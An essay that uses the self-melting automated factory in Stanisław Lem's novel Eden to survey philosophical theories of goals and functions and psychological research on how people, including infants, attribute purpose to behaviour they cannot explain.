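# Interpreting the apparently purposeless behaviour of an unknown intelligence

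## What is puzzling about a factory that melts down everything it makes?

The problem of interpreting apparently purposeless behaviour arises when an observer sees something act in an orderly way but cannot find a reason for it. Biologists face it with animals, and anthropologists with the customs of other peoples. Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have to plan for it, since they may one day find traces of a technology without knowing what it was for. The order suggests that somebody is responsible for the behaviour, but the lack of a known reason may mean that nobody is, or that the observer is looking for the wrong kind of reason.

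The Polish writer Stanisław Lem's novel *Eden* (1959) contains an unusually clear example. The crew of a crashed spaceship walk into an automated factory that makes objects, melts them down and makes them again. This is a build-and-destroy cycle, a process that repeatedly makes and unmakes something with no visible net product. *Imagining the Alien* (2026), a paper on how human habits of thought shape pictures of extraterrestrial life, names Lem, Arthur C. Clarke and Ted Chiang among the few authors who tried to imagine encounters unlike anything people know. Lem's factory is a useful example because the crew get their evidence in stages, argue about it, and much later meet a witness who can tell them part of the answer, although an invented factory proves nothing about real aliens.

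### Two days inside the factory

Lem gives the six crew members professions instead of names. In English they are the Captain, the Doctor, the Engineer, the Physicist, the Chemist and the Cyberneticist, who looks after the robots. A navigational error has brought them down on an unexplored planet. After digging their way out of the ship, they go looking for water and possibly help, and come to a kilometres-long wall that ripples like a curtain. Stones and a metal key vanish at its surface, but a dry twig from a local plant bounces off. The Doctor decides the wall must be some sort of filter. He burns a hole in it with his weapon, watches the hole close, and a few hours later walks through the wall.

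Inside, columns and tubes rotate, swell and change places as far as anyone can see. The Engineer, sneezing from the bitter fumes, says he finally understands that it is an automatic factory. Glowing lumps the size of a human head shoot out of wells in the floor and travel away inside the columns. He looks for the store of finished goods and, after more than an hour, seems to have found it. Black objects, now cold, drop into a trough and settle into a neat block. The Engineer nearly falls in while pulling one out.

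The Doctor watches the trough rise and change shape. An opening like a snout sucks in the whole load, which melts. He walks through the maze of columns, looking up to follow the molten material, and ends up where he started. The objects take shape, cool, stack up, melt and take shape again, with no output. The Engineer, who had called the place a factory and gone looking for its product, refuses to believe it. He traces the circuit himself, twice, and comes away shaking with anger. Lem writes that the others are just as astonished but take it more calmly.

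They carry one of the objects outside, where the Physicist uses it to weigh down the edge of the tent, and the Doctor remarks that it has at least been good for something. When pressed for an opinion, the Engineer can list the operations used to make it, which include pressing, setting transparent segments, heat treatment and polishing. He thinks it is part of something larger, but he doubts that it could ever work, because the links inside it connect to nothing, like an electrical circuit with pieces of insulation spliced into it. He admits that this is professional intuition and that he may be wrong. He is less guarded about the makers, calling them madmen and their civilisation one of lunatics.

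The next morning the crew go in again, further along the wall. Here the product is different, and the pieces differ from one another. They look like halves of fluted eggs, with stubs of pipe that ought to join to other parts. They have from two to eight open horns, and the extra horns often look unfinished. A valve-like plate fills the pipe in one piece, only partly fills it in another, and is missing from a third. In a piece that the Doctor calls Siamese twins, two plates have grown together into a figure of eight.

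A few hundred metres on, a whole section goes through the same motions with nothing in it. The Engineer first thinks the product must be transparent, but when he leans over and feels for it, nothing is there. This frightens the Chemist, while the Engineer has cheered up. In another section, machinery lays out objects in rows until a huge mass slides forward and takes in several rows at a time. The Engineer suggests that this is a full store and that a conveyor is returning its contents to the cycle. The Physicist asks how he knows it isn't the other way round. In the last section they visit, one department makes thick discs with ear-shaped handles, and a second cuts off the handles and replaces them with pieces of elliptical ring. The discs then go below ground and come back bare, ready for new handles.

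On the walk back, the Doctor calls the place a moving corpse. The Engineer says they have seen a remotely controlled installation for making various parts, which has drifted completely out of adjustment because nobody has looked after it. Nobody brings up the lunatics again, but they differ on how long the place has been neglected. The Cyberneticist says at least several decades, though he warns that this is a risky guess. The Engineer would not be surprised by two hundred years, and the Captain suggests a thousand. The Cyberneticist starts to work out a figure from the rate at which control systems go wrong, but the Engineer interrupts to say they don't know that the controls are electronic, and that the building material isn't even metal but something half liquid.

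### What an inhabitant later tells them

The planet's inhabitants have a small torso inside a much larger body, and the crew call them doublers. Late in the novel a doubler scientist reaches the ship, and the two sides talk through a computer that translates badly. The Physicist reports as certain that the factory's builders abandoned it when it was due to start production.

The reasons are less clear. About fifty years earlier, the authorities had adopted a plan of biological reconstruction and put almost the whole population through a series of operations, apparently to alter later generations by directed mutation. The theory behind the plan seems to have been wrong. Thousands of deformed children were born, some without eyes or noses, and many could not survive. The authorities dropped the plan and then denied it had ever existed. Officially, the mutations are a disease, and Rottensteiner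 (2019) points out in *Eden by Stanisław Lem* that there is officially no government that could have caused them. When the crew ask how many factories the plan involved, the computer answers that there were probably many, but none according to the official information.

Nobody finds out what the factory was going to make. The Cyberneticist suggests surgical apparatus, or things that only the reconstructed generations would have needed, but stresses that he is guessing. If the second guess is right, the Engineer could have studied his black object for the rest of his life without discovering its use, because it depended on bodies that never existed. Lem didn't explain this outside the book either, and Janusz R. Kowalczyk notes in an article for Culture.pl that he hardly ever commented on the novel.

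Hindsight aside, the crew did pretty well. Nobody was tending the plant, and "several decades at least" fits with fifty years. But "out of adjustment" implies that the plant once worked properly, and it may never have. The doubler also never explains the melting, which could be a fault, the overflow from a full store, or a trial run that nobody came back to stop. And the whole account rests on one informant, whose society punishes people for spreading this kind of information, and who spoke through a translator that turned several of his other answers into near gibberish.

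Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, gives a slightly different history, in which this civilisation perfected biological evolution instead of machines, produced "living" factories and then the plan for a new population, and failed at both. In the novel, the crew suppose that the factory was there to serve the plan. The "living" part does fit the half-liquid building material and a garbled answer about the energy source that keeps repeating the syllable "bio".

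### Goals, functions and waste

The crew want to know what the factory is for, which is really several questions. A goal is an outcome that a system itself steers towards, correcting for disturbances. The factory's wall seems to have one. When the Doctor burned a hole in it, the ripples slowed near the damage, and then something black and finger-like ran round the edge and sealed the hole. The empty section inside shows no such correction. It has no material to work on, but it keeps running and does nothing to get any.

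A function is what a part or process is for, because of its design, its selection history or its role in a larger system. Philosophers disagree about which of these counts, but none of them requires any steering. The handles on the discs presumably had a function in somebody's design, even though a neighbouring machine was cutting them off. "Purpose" here means either a goal or a function, where the difference doesn't matter.

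A process can also have by-products, which are effects that its maker did not intend and that were not selected for during its history. The bitter smell in the factory looks like one, but the crew later recognise the same smell on a dead doubler, which makes it harder to be sure that the smell is only a by-product.

Waste is the use of energy or material that serves no goal or function, so nobody can judge a process wasteful without knowing its goals and functions. The Engineer made that judgement about the factory on the first evening. It would probably be wrong in another case in the novel, where work also yields little product. The crew find a settlement beside a large number of graves, and the doubler describes it, as far as the translation allows, as an isolated group that keeps itself captive without guards. The computer answers both yes and no on whether the group produces anything.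 One of the crew suggests that the labour may have no productive purpose because it is a punishment, in which case its pointlessness would serve a function.

### Torture or writing

Two human habits make the factory harder to interpret. Anthropocentrism is taking human beings as the standard for judging other behaviour, as when someone calls the factory useless because no industry on Earth would run it that way. Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human. When the Engineer calls the factory's makers mad, he is being anthropomorphic as well as anthropocentric, because he attributes a human condition to beings he knows nothing about.

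The factory is puzzling partly because of the words the crew use for it. Gawrońska (2012), in *GoLem(s) in Eden*, describes how they try to force the planet into earthly categories by naming whatever they meet, and argues that the name often only hides that nobody knows what the thing is. "Factory", "finished product" and "store" are such names. The narration also repeatedly describes the place in bodily terms, with gullets, snouts and swallowing. If the Engineer had called it a stomach when he came through the wall, the crew would not have looked for finished products.

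The clearest misreading in the book concerns the doublers' bodies. When the Doctor dissects the first one, he finds inside it a fragment of thin tube with a sharp, slanting tip, like a hypodermic needle. Other doublers turn out to have tubes in them as well. As Gawrońska says, this conjures up torture or oppressive experiments. In fact the tubes are for writing. Doublers have electrical organs on both sides of the large body, and the tube carries the charge that they write with. Every newborn gets one, and the Cyberneticist compares the custom to piercing girls' ears. (Gawrońska calls the tubes natural organs, but in the novel somebody fits them, and the owner then has to learn to use them.)

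The rest of the novel doesn't support dismissing sinister readings of strange things as a human failing. The crew also find ditches and wells containing dead doublers, and some of them, in Rottensteiner's summary, wonder about mass executions. The society does in fact kill many of the failures of its experiment. In both cases the crew had physical remains but no testimony. They were badly wrong about the tubes and roughly right about the bodies, and they couldn't have told which suspicion was right from how each felt at the time.

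### The rival explanations

If no doubler ever comes to the ship, an observer at the factory has at least seven possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

The loop may have a hidden function. Perhaps the melting is the useful part and the objects are only a convenient form for the material between heatings, or perhaps the material spoils if it stands still. Rottensteiner writes that the loop serves no "recognizable" purpose, which leaves room for a hidden one. This idea is very hard to refute, because failing to find a function, however long one looks, doesn't show that there isn't one.

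Or the objects may be a by-product. If the columns exist to move heat, solid lumps could form in them the way scale forms in a kettle. Scale doesn't usually have rows of graded crystals and polished surfaces, so this explanation looks weak, at least for the first day's objects.

The crew's explanation is that the factory is malfunctioning. This implies that it had a purpose, since a thing can only go wrong relative to what it was supposed to do, but not that anybody who cared about the purpose is still around. The behaviour could also be a test or maintenance run, which requires no fault. A plant that turns out sample parts and recycles them until an inspector arrives would look much like the loop the Doctor traced, and so would machinery that has to keep moving to avoid seizing up.

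A display or message is meant to impress, warn or inform a watcher. That does not fit well with a process that runs behind a wall and carries on even when six strangers walk around inside it. Visitors can easily overrate their importance as an audience. In Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), which *Imagining the Alien* discusses, an alien ship crosses the Solar System and ignores human attempts to communicate.

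The factory could be a form of play or ritual. Its makers would then care about the making, for its own sake or because custom requires it, and what happened to the product afterwards would hardly matter. But observers also call behaviour "ritual" when they can't think of another explanation, so anyone who proposes it should be able to say what evidence would count against it.

That leaves a natural process, with no designer and no goal. Lem himself gave a reason not to dismiss this explanation, even for a building full of conveyors. In his novel *The Invincible* (1964), an expedition meets a black cloud of tiny robots, which Jarzębski describes as the product of an "inorganic evolution" of mechanisms. So something could be entirely machinery without anyone having meant it to be the way it is. Jarzębski also recalls the story "Invasion", where scientists work out how some pear-like forms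 from space develop and what conditions they need, but still cannot say what the invasion is for. He observes that people are used to looking everywhere for a conscious intention, and some phenomena may not have one.

Madness, the Engineer's first thought, is not on the list. A mad builder could have built anything, including a factory that worked, so assuming madness doesn't help us predict anything about this one. The explanation is still somewhat tempting. In *The Investigation*, another Lem novel of 1959, a policeman faced with corpses that disappear from graveyards can come up only with "crime, madness or a macabre joke".

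## What makes a process purposeful?

The purpose of the factory in *Eden* could be a goal its machinery steers towards, the job somebody built it to do, or the role it plays in something larger. Philosophers and scientists have based theories of purpose on each of these, and they lead to different conclusions about a factory that melts down its own product.

### Steering by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to that work a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which became a famous attempt to define purpose without mentioning minds. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposes studying any object through its inputs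 and outputs, ignoring what is inside. It calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that negative feedback steers an object towards a goal. The gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, so signals from the goal hold back any output that would overshoot it. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, and the paper counts it as a machine with a purpose of its own. A gun doesn't qualify, because people use it for a purpose but it can fire just as well at nothing. A clock doesn't qualify either, because although somebody designed it for a purpose and its motion is orderly, the motion isn't directed towards any final condition.

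Lem's melting loop looks most like the clock. The crew see nothing that compares the pieces with a standard and adjusts the process to match, and the misshapen pieces suggest that nothing does. The factory's output does go back in as input, and engineers sometimes call any such arrangement "feedback", but Rosenblueth and colleagues set that broader sense aside because an amplifier can return part of its output to itself without correcting anything. The wall is closer to the torpedo, because damage starts the repair and the repair stops when the hole is gone.

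Feedback can also go wrong in a way that hides the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, gets a stronger signal, turns back too hard and swings wider each time until it misses. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, who tries to lift a glass of water and spills it because the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth. A factory could be in a similar state. If its controls were meant to hold the stock at a steady level but reacted too strongly, it would melt down a full store, run short, make too much and melt that down as well. Visitors would see a build-and-destroy cycle with a goal behind it. Taking away half the stock might show the difference, since a controller would change its timing and clockwork wouldn't. (Carrying off a single object, as the crew did,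 would hardly be enough.)

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected that these definitions cover far too much. The 1943 essay defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. The essay never defines "correlation", which Taylor takes to mean that two things have some mutual relation. On that reading, a firework that burns its own fuel and lands on a shed roof has reached a final condition correlated with the shed. The factory would achieve one goal whenever a load settled in the trough and another whenever the trough emptied.

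Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in a human purpose. Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* had made a similar point in the 1920s. Ducasse thought that keeping its equilibrium doesn't make a thing purposive, and that people call the equilibrium an "end" because they take an interest in it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In one example, which *The Things We Do* quotes, a car is chasing a man, and they ask whether it matters to the analysis if a human driver or automatic controls are steering. The man should run in either case. The example works well against anyone who thinks that only a thing with a mind can pursue something. It doesn't help with the firework, though, because showing that a driverless car can have a goal doesn't show that the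 definition excludes things that have none.

### The marble in the bowl

Later defenders of the approach tried to say more exactly what steering looks like from outside. The philosopher Ernest Nagel used two marks, persistence and plasticity. Behaviour is persistent if the system adjusts to disturbances that threaten to keep it from the goal, and plastic if the system can reach the same goal by different paths or from different starting points. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates this with the water in mammals' blood, which stays close to 90%. After a long drink or a hard run, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level is back to normal.

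A marble in a bowl is also persistent and plastic. It returns to the bottom if you knock it, and it ends up there wherever on the side you release it. But hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Any definition of a goal in terms of steering has the same problem unless it defines steering in a way that excludes the marble.

Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent of one another. Bedau tries out several readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

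- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing.
- If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
- Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated gets rid of the magnetic pendulum, but also of the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

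In a later version, Nagel required the system's own structure to produce the balance, as the governor does in a steam engine. Without the governor, the engine can run at any speed. But a marble in a bowl also meets this requirement, since it would not keep rolling back to the same place without the bowl.

Complicated causes are not enough to make a system goal-directed. Bedau illustrates this with one pendulum hung from another in a gravity-free chamber, with the magnet powered by a distant waterfall and the temperature dependent on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This system is very complicated but has no goal. Similarly, the complexity of a kilometres-long building full of moving columns is a reason to ask about a builder, but not to think that the machinery itself has a goal.

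Two of Bedau's points make the factory especially hard to interpret. First, an equilibrium can be a regular motion, like the swing of a frictionless pendulum, as well as a state of rest. If someone interrupted the melting loop and it settled back into its old rhythm, that would show that the loop was stable, but not that anything was aiming at it. Second, a broken system can be persistent and plastic in reaching the wrong state. If a jammed gate sends every finished object back to be melted, melting counts as the factory's goal under the behavioural test.

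*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* instead distinguishes purposeful processes from "terminal" ones, which run until some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum and then stop. Falling objects, magnets that pull each other together and sugar that dissolves in tea are all terminal. This rules out the marble, but it doesn't settle whether the factory is purposeful. The factory has a source of power and never runs down, but it may not be aiming at anything either.

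In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2016) keeps persistence and plasticity and explains them by a thing's place within something larger. On his account, the smaller thing is partly free to wander under local forces, while a larger field around it directs it in a general way. A bacterium in a sugar gradient, for example, tumbles off in random directions, but the gradient tends to bring it to the food wherever it started. Goal-directedness appears at intermediate levels of freedom and direction. The glowing lumps in Lem's factory have almost no freedom, since the columns carry them along, and a lump that fell out would presumably stay on the floor.

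Some people who work with this theory accept its implication that goals exist throughout inanimate nature, and McShea and Babcock question the usual sharp division between systems that can seek or prefer things and systems that can't. Nagel had objected to defining goals this broadly, because a term that applies to nearly every process doesn't tell us much about any of them.

Bedau suggests that the marble isn't goal-directed because its motion has no value for anything. If an animal kept its balance using an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl, the motion would be the same, but it would be good for the animal, and it would be natural to say that the organ had a function and belonged to a goal-directed system. Only a thing with interests of its own can benefit in this sense. Water is good for a plant, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool would stop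 without it. If Bedau is right, the crew could never tell whether the factory was purposeful just by watching it, because they would also have to know whether it benefited anybody.

It seems odd, though, to make goals depend on a beneficiary. A torpedo that outlasts the navy that launched it benefits nobody, but it still chases ships. Value may have more to do with what a thing is for than with what goal it pursues. Bedau could perhaps accept this, since he claims only that value is part of what the marble lacks.

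In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) traces the trouble to defining goals by outward behaviour at all. He gives the example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up. No signals can reach the fish from the missing stream, so feedback alone can't explain what it is doing. Okasha suggests that the most promising common feature of goal-directed behaviour is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Nagel had rejected an earlier theory of this kind, the biologist Ernst Mayr's idea of an evolved program, partly because observers can't see the program. Okasha replies that this objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. He too rejects the program, but because he considers it a doubtful metaphor from computing.

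The factory might also have an inner representation of a goal. Its controls might contain a pattern for the finished object, compare every piece with it, and send every piece to be melted because none matches. The factory would then have a goal but fail to reach it on every round. To check whether the pattern exists, somebody would have to look for it in controls of a kind that nobody in the crew understands.

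### History and present role

Things that don't steer towards a goal can still have functions. As Okasha says, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Similarly, the black object that the crew use as a tent weight does nothing by itself, but it may once have had a function.

Philosophers have two main accounts of what gives a thing its function. On the selected-effect account, which Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different versions, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping, unlike the noise, kept earlier animals alive to reproduce. Tugby notes that philosophers of biology often use the same sort of history to justify talk of goals. For artefacts, the maker's choice takes the place of natural selection. The account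 also works well for things that break. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its failure does not change why hearts exist.

Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in the 1970s. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. A physiologist can work out what the heart does for the circulation without knowing anything about evolution. But the investigator chooses the system and the capacity, so the heart's thumping noise also has a function if the chosen capacity is a doctor's ability to diagnose disease with a stethoscope.

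Suppose the owners of a car plant have left the machines running, and one machine presses doors while another drops them back into the furnace. On the selected-effect account, the press is still for making car doors, because that is why somebody installed it, but on the causal-role account it has lost that function, because it no longer contributes to making cars. It may now have other roles. An investigator who took the loop as the system could correctly say that the furnace functions to supply the press with metal and the press functions to supply the furnace with doors. The Doctor's walk round the circuit in *Eden* would support this kind of analysis, which could be complete and accurate without explaining what the factory was for.

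Lem's factory is a harder case than the car plant, because its builders left before production began. It has never done what they wanted it to do, so it has no past performance to give it a function. Millikan's theory allows a new device to get its function from its makers' intentions, which would cover the factory. The function would then depend on the builders' plans, and the machinery might preserve very little of those plans.

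A single piece of behaviour can also have a goal and a different function. Wright's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with lamps show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, so Wright takes that to be the goal. He says the function is to keep their oxygen supply steady, since oxygen levels vary with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology, since the advantage is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Someone with a lamp could discover the goal without knowing the function, and the crew are in a similar position with the wall. They know that it closes holes, but the function might be to keep something in, keep something out or hold the roof up.

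Even if we knew the full history, we might not be able to identify a single function. Okasha points out that a trait's effects form a long causal chain, and which of them we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. If closing the hole keeps out dust, which keeps the product clean, which keeps the customers healthy, any of these effects could be called the function of the repair.

### Three stances and some Martians

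The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks which way of looking at a system lets an observer predict it well. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) explains Dennett's three "stances" using his example of a chess computer. From the physical stance, you predict the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume the computer will run its program as designed. From the intentional stance, which is the practical choice for someone playing against the computer, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best gets it what it wants.

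The crew can't take the physical stance towards the factory because they don't know what it is made of. The Engineer takes the design stance when he expects a store of finished goods, but his prediction fails, as design-stance predictions do when a thing isn't working as designed. The intentional stance does no better. If the factory wanted black objects, it wouldn't melt them, and if it wanted to melt things, it would have no reason to polish them first. It might want something nobody has thought of, but the crew can't use the intentional stance to predict what it will do until somebody identifies what that is.

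Dennett claims that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. This seems to make minds depend on the observer's ignorance, a problem he raises himself. He imagines Martians so good at physics that people are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of moving particles and can predict, days ahead, what marks will appear on the paper tape as the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to suppose that a broker wants or believes anything. Does it follow that, from the Martians' point of view, the brokers have no beliefs?

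He answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker ordered some shares. But the broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. All these possible movements are orders for those shares. Anyone who can't see that has missed a pattern that supports predictions, and the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it.

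Realists reply that a description can be useful, and can even pick out a real pattern, without a mind behind it. beim Graben's example is an experiment by the physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson, who floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains formed snake-like structures that pumped water out at both ends. When a snake picked up a plastic bead, the bead became its head and the snake began to swim. It collected loose spheres, grew and sped up. "It is hunting for spheres" is a useful description of what the snake does, although mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid physics explain it completely. beim Graben concludes that a believer must be predictable from the intentional stance, but that this predictability isn't enough to make something a believer.

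Okasha gives a living example, *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to scan the ground and plan a route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule based on whether they see horizontal lines. Dennett can answer that the intentional stance fails here by his own standard, because an observer who credits the spider with a plan will make wrong predictions once somebody rearranges the lines.

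In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that is a harder case for Dennett. It holds a conversation by looking up a stored, sensible reply to anything a person could say. The intentional stance would never fail with this machine, but Block denied that it would have any intelligence. Okasha points out that no experiment can detect a difference between real and apparent belief if that difference never affects behaviour.

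The two sides disagree less about the factory than about minds in general. Dennett's Martians show that complete physical knowledge can leave out a real pattern, and the nickel snakes show that a lifelike pattern can come from something nobody would credit with beliefs. Both can be true. An observer who finds that the intentional stance works on an unknown machine has therefore learned something about it, and has a good reason to look inside before calling it a mind. (Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a formal relative of the stance that does look at a machine's internal states.)

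### Maker, process and machine

Asking whether a process is purposeful can mean asking at least three things: what its maker wanted, what the process does now, and whether the machine has goals of its own. The crew in *Eden* argue about the factory without separating these questions. When the Engineer sees the objects melt and calls the builders lunatics, he treats an answer about the process as an answer about the maker.

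Each question needs a different kind of evidence. The builders' intentions are a historical question, so records and witnesses are more useful than further observation of the columns. It is much easier to find out what the process does now, which the Doctor does by following the material round. To learn whether the machine has goals, somebody has to disturb it and, if possible, examine its controls. The hole that the Doctor burns in the wall gives the clearest result of this kind.

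Whether a process has a goal is a separate question from whether its maker had one. A roulette wheel has no goal, although its makers want it to be unpredictable. Plankton have a goal but no maker. A torpedo that turns round and homes in on the ship that fired it has a goal, but its makers didn't want that result.

The management theorist Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adopts this view for networks of chemical reactions. That may be a sensible way to study chemistry, where there is no maker to ask about. At the factory, this view would make melting the purpose by definition, so nobody could say that anything had gone wrong.

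An observer can also look for the goal in too small a thing. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* warns biologists against crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to the larger whole, and calls this a form of the metonymic fallacy. The factory may have been such a part. The authorities who planned to rebuild the population had an aim, and the factory could have served it without having any aim of its own.

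In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) want to settle whether a system has goals by experiment rather than by prior rules about which kinds of thing can have them. For the factory, that would mean proposing a goal, such as keeping a certain number of objects in stock, then removing some or blocking a conveyor to see whether the plant makes up the loss another way. If it did, the crew would have good evidence that the machinery was working towards a goal. They would still have to find out why anyone had built it to do that.

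## How do people read behaviour they cannot explain?

People often decide within seconds that something has a purpose, based on how it moves, and they rarely test the idea first. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what prompts these judgments. The crew in *Eden* also judged quickly, calling the place a factory before they had found a product.

### Triangles with tempers

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a stop-motion film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others all described the shapes as living things, mostly people but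 birds in two cases, and 19 of them wrote a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

The experimenters told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and their answers agreed surprisingly often. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted protection. Heider and Simmel then played the film backwards to 44 more women. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories had much less in common. One described a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another a man struggling with Fate and Evil. Heider and Simmel had asked both groups what kind of person each shape was, so the best evidence that people see shapes this way spontaneously comes from the 34 women who got no such hint.

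*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers kept using the same film, so much of the work on this famous result depends on one set of movements. The viewers were partly right to see an intention, because somebody had moved the cardboard to look like a fight and a chase. Their mistake was to attribute the intention to the triangles. Someone observing a strange machine can make the same mistake by seeing real signs of its maker's intentions and attributing those intentions to the machine.

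### The shortest way to a goal

People start looking for goals in infancy. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed infants an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once the infants were used to it, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The infants then looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which psychologists take as a sign that the jump surprised them. Novelty alone would predict the opposite, because the infants had already seen the jump many times.

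Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same result in nine-month-old infants. They explain it by a "principle of rational action", under which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. A jump meets this condition only when there is an obstacle to clear. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, report that infants too young to reach for things are also sensitive to how efficient an action is, once they have had some experience of acting on objects themselves.

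The 1995 paper on the jumping circle used Dennett's term "intentional stance", but three years later Csibra and Gergely made the weaker claim that an infant can apply the principle using only the action, its end state and the obstacles, without supposing that the circle wants or believes anything. In another of their studies, infants responded similarly after the experimenters removed the cues that make a shape look alive. Csibra and Gergely admit they can't rule out that infants attribute desires to the circle. But if their claim is right, people can see something as directed at a goal before forming any view on whether it has a mind.

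The principle fails when someone pretends or acts on a false belief, since the action then doesn't suit the real situation. Csibra and Gergely suggest that older children handle these cases by imagining a world in which the action would make sense and assuming that the other person has that world in mind. Adults can do the same with almost any behaviour. For example, someone who sees a factory melt its products can suppose that the builders believed something that would justify it.

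Infants also seem to expect efficiency from agents who work together. In *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, Mascaro and Csibra (2022) showed 32 fourteen-month-olds animations in which each agent acted efficiently but their combined actions were sometimes wasteful. The infants looked longer at the wasteful combinations, by a fairly large margin (0.79 standard deviations). Similarly, in Lem's disc department, one machine fits handles and another cuts them off, though each may do its own job well.

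### A lamp switched on with the forehead

If someone uses an odd method when an easier one is available, the principle of rational action implies that the odd method has some advantage. Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested this in 2002 with 14-month-olds, who watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do it with her hands free, and others while she held a blanket around herself as if cold. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of the hands-free group used their foreheads, compared with 21% of the other group. The experimenters concluded that infants in the blanket group took the blanket as the reason she didn't use her hands, while those in the hands-free group inferred that using her forehead had some advantage.

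Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket was just distracting. They tested 58 infants and at first found the same difference, with ten out of 14 copying the forehead touch when the adult's hands were free and four out of 14 when they weren't. For another group, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up to let the infants get used to it. Her hands were just as busy, and her reason for using her forehead was if anything more obvious, but 11 out of 15 infants copied her, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. The reverse test, which added red smiley faces to the hands-free version as a distraction, was less clear. Eight out of 15 infants copied, which was not significantly different from either original group.

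In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference in copying between children who could see the adult's hands and those who could not. Of their 63 children, half of those in a laboratory and 42% of those at home or in day care copied the forehead touch. But the adult in these studies never pretended to be cold, so the children may not have understood why she had covered her hands. Heimann and colleagues also describe a third explanation, that infants copy what their own bodies can easily match. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, as the adult did in the hands-free version.

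The jumping-circle results don't depend on any of this, because those infants didn't copy anything. It is much less certain that one-year-olds who see a strange method infer that it must have a hidden advantage.

### When the movement is the goal

Much human activity isn't an efficient way to achieve anything outside itself. In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) studied how adults interpret deliberate movements that accomplish nothing. They distinguish external goals, such as reaching an object, from movement-based goals, where the person just intends to move that way. They hypothesised that observers infer a movement-based goal when an action is clearly deliberate but isn't an efficient way to achieve any plausible external goal.

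In the first experiment, a cartoon character called Tim hopped from side to side in a regular pattern. For 26 viewers, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, so the hops looked like sorting. Another 102 watched the same hops in an empty space. All 128 said Tim was acting deliberately. Everyone who saw the balls said he meant to sort them. Of those who saw the empty space, 50 (49%) said he meant to make the movements, with answers such as "to jump, and then slide".

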